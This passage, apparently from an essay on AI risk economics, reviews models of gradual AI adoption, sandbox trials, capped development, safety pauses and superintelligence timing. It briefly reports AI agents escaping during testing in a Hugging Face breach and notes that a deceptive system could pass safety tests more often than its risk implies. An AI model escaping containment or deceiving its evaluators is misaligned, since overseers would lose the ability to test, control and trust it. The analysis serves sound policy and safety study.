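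The readings can distinguish the two possibilities only when the concentration is between 0.2 and 0.7, because the two predictions are identical outside that range. So a manager can find out which is correct only by going above 0.2, which risks crossing the threshold. Bond and Loomis found that some experimentation was optimal over a wide range of conditions and beliefs, but that its expected benefits were small.

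### Learning by using AI or by waiting

Economists who study AI policy disagree about whether uncertainty is a reason to slow down. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt a risky new technology gradually at first and then faster, as it learns about the dangers. If the potential damage is proportional to the productivity gains, society should adopt a technology more slowly when it promises faster growth.

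Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes one assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model and reaches a different conclusion. In their model, people learn about the dangers as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology, which Gans calls lab learning. Gans assumes instead that people discover harms only through use, so they learn nothing by waiting, and finds that this generally favours faster adoption.

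His model has two periods. Society chooses how widely to adopt AI in the first, and if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out equals the share of full adoption it has chosen. It can then adjust in the second. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period but does damage of 4 if AI is harmful, and that the second period counts 90% as much as the first. Without any learning, society should adopt AI if the chance that it is harmful is below 25%. Gans's payoffs then imply the following choices for the first period:

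| Chance that AI is harmful | Adoption if people can reverse it | Adoption if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 69% |
| 27% | 100% | 45% |
| 35% | 100% | None |
| 45% | None | None |

When people can reverse adoption, they should adopt AI fully even if they think it is 35% likely to be harmful, because they can use what they learn from one bad period in the next. The cut-off is 39%. (The formula in the January 2024 draft would give 61% because of a sign error.) When they can't reverse adoption, full use still reveals any harm, but they can't act on it. They may do better to adopt partially, so that they can expand if no harm appears and limit the damage if it does.

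Partial adoption offers this protection because damage in Gans's model is proportional to use, so a harmful technology adopted at 45% does 45% of the damage it would do at full adoption. Loss of control might not scale with use, since a single copy of a sufficiently capable system could cause it. Irreversibility is also milder in his model, where people are stuck with a harmful technology but it doesn't resist them.

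Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose sandbox trials in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, and their proposal has the same limitation. A regulator would either allow a new system's release or require a trial with a limited number of users, then use the results to approve or withdraw it. They prefer this to taxing harms because developers tend to be more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society, and a regulator can't observe what developers believe. Their example is Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026.

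In their model, trials are valuable when uncertainty is high and deployment is reversible, and harm to others grows with the number of users. But limiting users would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened in an internal evaluation with no customers. If a system can cause irreversible harm before release, the regulator would have to intervene before the trial.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) is closer to the problem of an irreversible threshold. It assumes that nobody can undo research, since people who learn to build a bomb will always know how. In its model, developers learn about the dangers only by advancing, and they keep what they learn to themselves. The regulator doesn't know how they learn, or even whether there is anything to learn before a disaster.

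In Koh and Sanguanmoo's analysis, the rule that does best in the worst case combines a fixed fee for taking part with a hard cap on how far developers may go. Below the cap, developers pay nothing extra for advancing, so the rule doesn't discourage them from acting on bad news. At the cap they have to stop, however confident they are. The cap is there because developers may become slightly more optimistic each time nothing goes wrong, which can be just enough to keep them going when the regulator, with the same evidence, would want them to stop.

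Suppose that, on the scale from 0 to 100, crossing the threshold does 40 units of harm to society, but developers bear only 20 of them. Developers would stop at 80, but society would want them to stop at 60. A regulator could set the cap at 60 and raise it to 70 if a test it trusted gave no alarm. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that an adjustable cap like this is best when regulators are learning too, provided that it moves only with the regulator's beliefs and not with a developer's growing confidence.

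None of these four models of AI development includes a threshold at an unknown level that is harmless to approach and irreversible to cross. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the technology is either beneficial or harmful from the start. The models that include such a threshold come from environmental economics. In those models, developers lose their best reason for going further, which is the prospect of learning something useful.

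### What people can learn during a pause

If advancing reveals the threshold too late, developers might learn by waiting instead. Waiting can show whether they have already crossed a threshold whose effects are slow to appear, but it won't by itself reveal one that is still ahead. It also gives researchers a chance to build better tests and safeguards.

Slowing down doesn't by itself reduce the danger from an unknown threshold. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested capping the existential risk that each frontier company may create, for example at 1% a month. Under the uniform prior, a 1% cap would let a single developer advance by 0.4 units a month at 60 and by 0.2 at 80. Getting from 60 to 80 would take nearly six years instead of a few months, but the chance of crossing the threshold on the way would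 still be 50%. The cap helps only if people use the extra time well, and enforcing it would require knowing the hazard rate.

This is because an unknown threshold is a step hazard, which depends on how far developers advance, not how fast. Slowing down can increase the total risk if there is also a state hazard, which builds up with time. With a state hazard of 2% a month, developers who stopped at 60 for good would have a 30% chance of getting through five years without trouble. They would have to reduce the state hazard with better safeguards, or withdraw the system.

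Gan calculates when a pause is worth its risk. A pause stops the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues. If researchers spend the time on safety, what they learn reduces every later hazard by the same proportion. For a short pause, after which development continues along the same path as before,

value of a month's pause = safety knowledge gained × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still

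Gan's numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. They cover an 18-month period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, the estimated chance of catastrophe over that period is 75%.

At the start, a month's pause removes about 8% of the hazard still ahead and adds very little hazard of its own, because the current model is not yet very dangerous. By month 16, the same pause does more harm than good. Three quarters of the total hazard comes in the last three months, so a pause then prolongs exposure to a very dangerous system when little hazard remains ahead for new knowledge to reduce. A year's pause at the start, with computing power moved from capability research to safety, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

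Researchers might learn more from a pause nearer the threshold, since they could study systems closer to the ones that matter. Gan tests this by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and that half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end. Under both assumptions, the best time to begin a year-long pause is just after month 9, which gives a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. If only one of the assumptions holds, it is best to pause at or near the start.

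In this scenario, developers lose little by pausing too early and could lose a great deal by pausing too late. By knowledge, Gan means the results of safety research rather than knowledge of where the threshold is. In the model, this research makes a given level of capability less dangerous, which is like moving the threshold further away, and it can work even if nobody ever finds out where the threshold was.

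How far to advance depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If it produced no knowledge, limiting the computing power for capability research enough to delay development by a year would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, because developers would spend longer with dangerous systems. This result depends on the assumption that the danger ends once AI outperforms the experts, perhaps because a system still under control could help control its successors. If the danger continues after that point, reaching it sooner offers much less protection.

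In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues for pausing late. Once a system capable of superintelligence exists, safety researchers can examine it directly and use its abilities in their research, instead of having to work with weaker predecessors. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months after that, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build such a system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

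Bostrom also models safety tests during the pause. He starts with seven equally likely levels of risk between 1% and 99%, which average 50%. A system's chance of failing each test equals its risk of catastrophe. One pass lowers the average risk to about 20%, and three passes lower it to about 9%, even before counting any improvement in the system. Further passes help less, because it is hard to distinguish a 5% risk from a 20% one with these tests. He concludes that developers should decide in advance how to respond to each possible set of results, rather than choose a launch date. His model leaves out deception, which would let a system pass more often than its level of risk implies.

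The larger weakness is that in Bostrom's model, the risk comes mainly from launching the system, while building and studying it are comparatively safe. Developers can therefore pause after building it. In Gan's model, both training a stronger system and keeping it risk catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach supports Gan on this point because the agents escaped during testing. If developers can cross the danger threshold during training or testing, a pause just before deployment may come too late.

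Bostrom's willingness to move fast also reflects his choice to count only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average and might live about 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing. On those figures, launching immediately would raise their life expectancy unless the risk of killing everyone was above 97%, so the loss in the stopping rule is small compared with the benefit. Counting future generations would make the loss enormously larger, and Bostrom left that analysis for later. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on his specific numbers. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, objects that the paper argues for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

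Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, asks what gamble would be rational for humanity. As Bostrom summarises the model, people should wait to deploy AGI as long as the proportional yearly gain in safety exceeds the yearly risk of some other catastrophe. If another year of research would raise the chance of a safe launch from 95% to 96%, and the other risks came to 0.2% a year, they should wait. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be worth taking.

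Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so developers can catch up quickly when they resume. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points even if nobody learns anything, because developers spend less time at the later, more dangerous levels. But this result depends on the assumptions that moving faster doesn't make each step more dangerous and that a catastrophe is apparent immediately. If trouble takes months to appear, developers who rush to catch up will have made more untested progress by then, and could lose some of the safety that the pause gained.

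Bostrom lists other ways in which a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when a pause would help. This weakens the case for stopping at the first alarm. On the scale from 0 to 100, a false alarm at 60 would delay developers by some months, but it could also prevent a pause at 80, where the next ten units are twice as dangerous.
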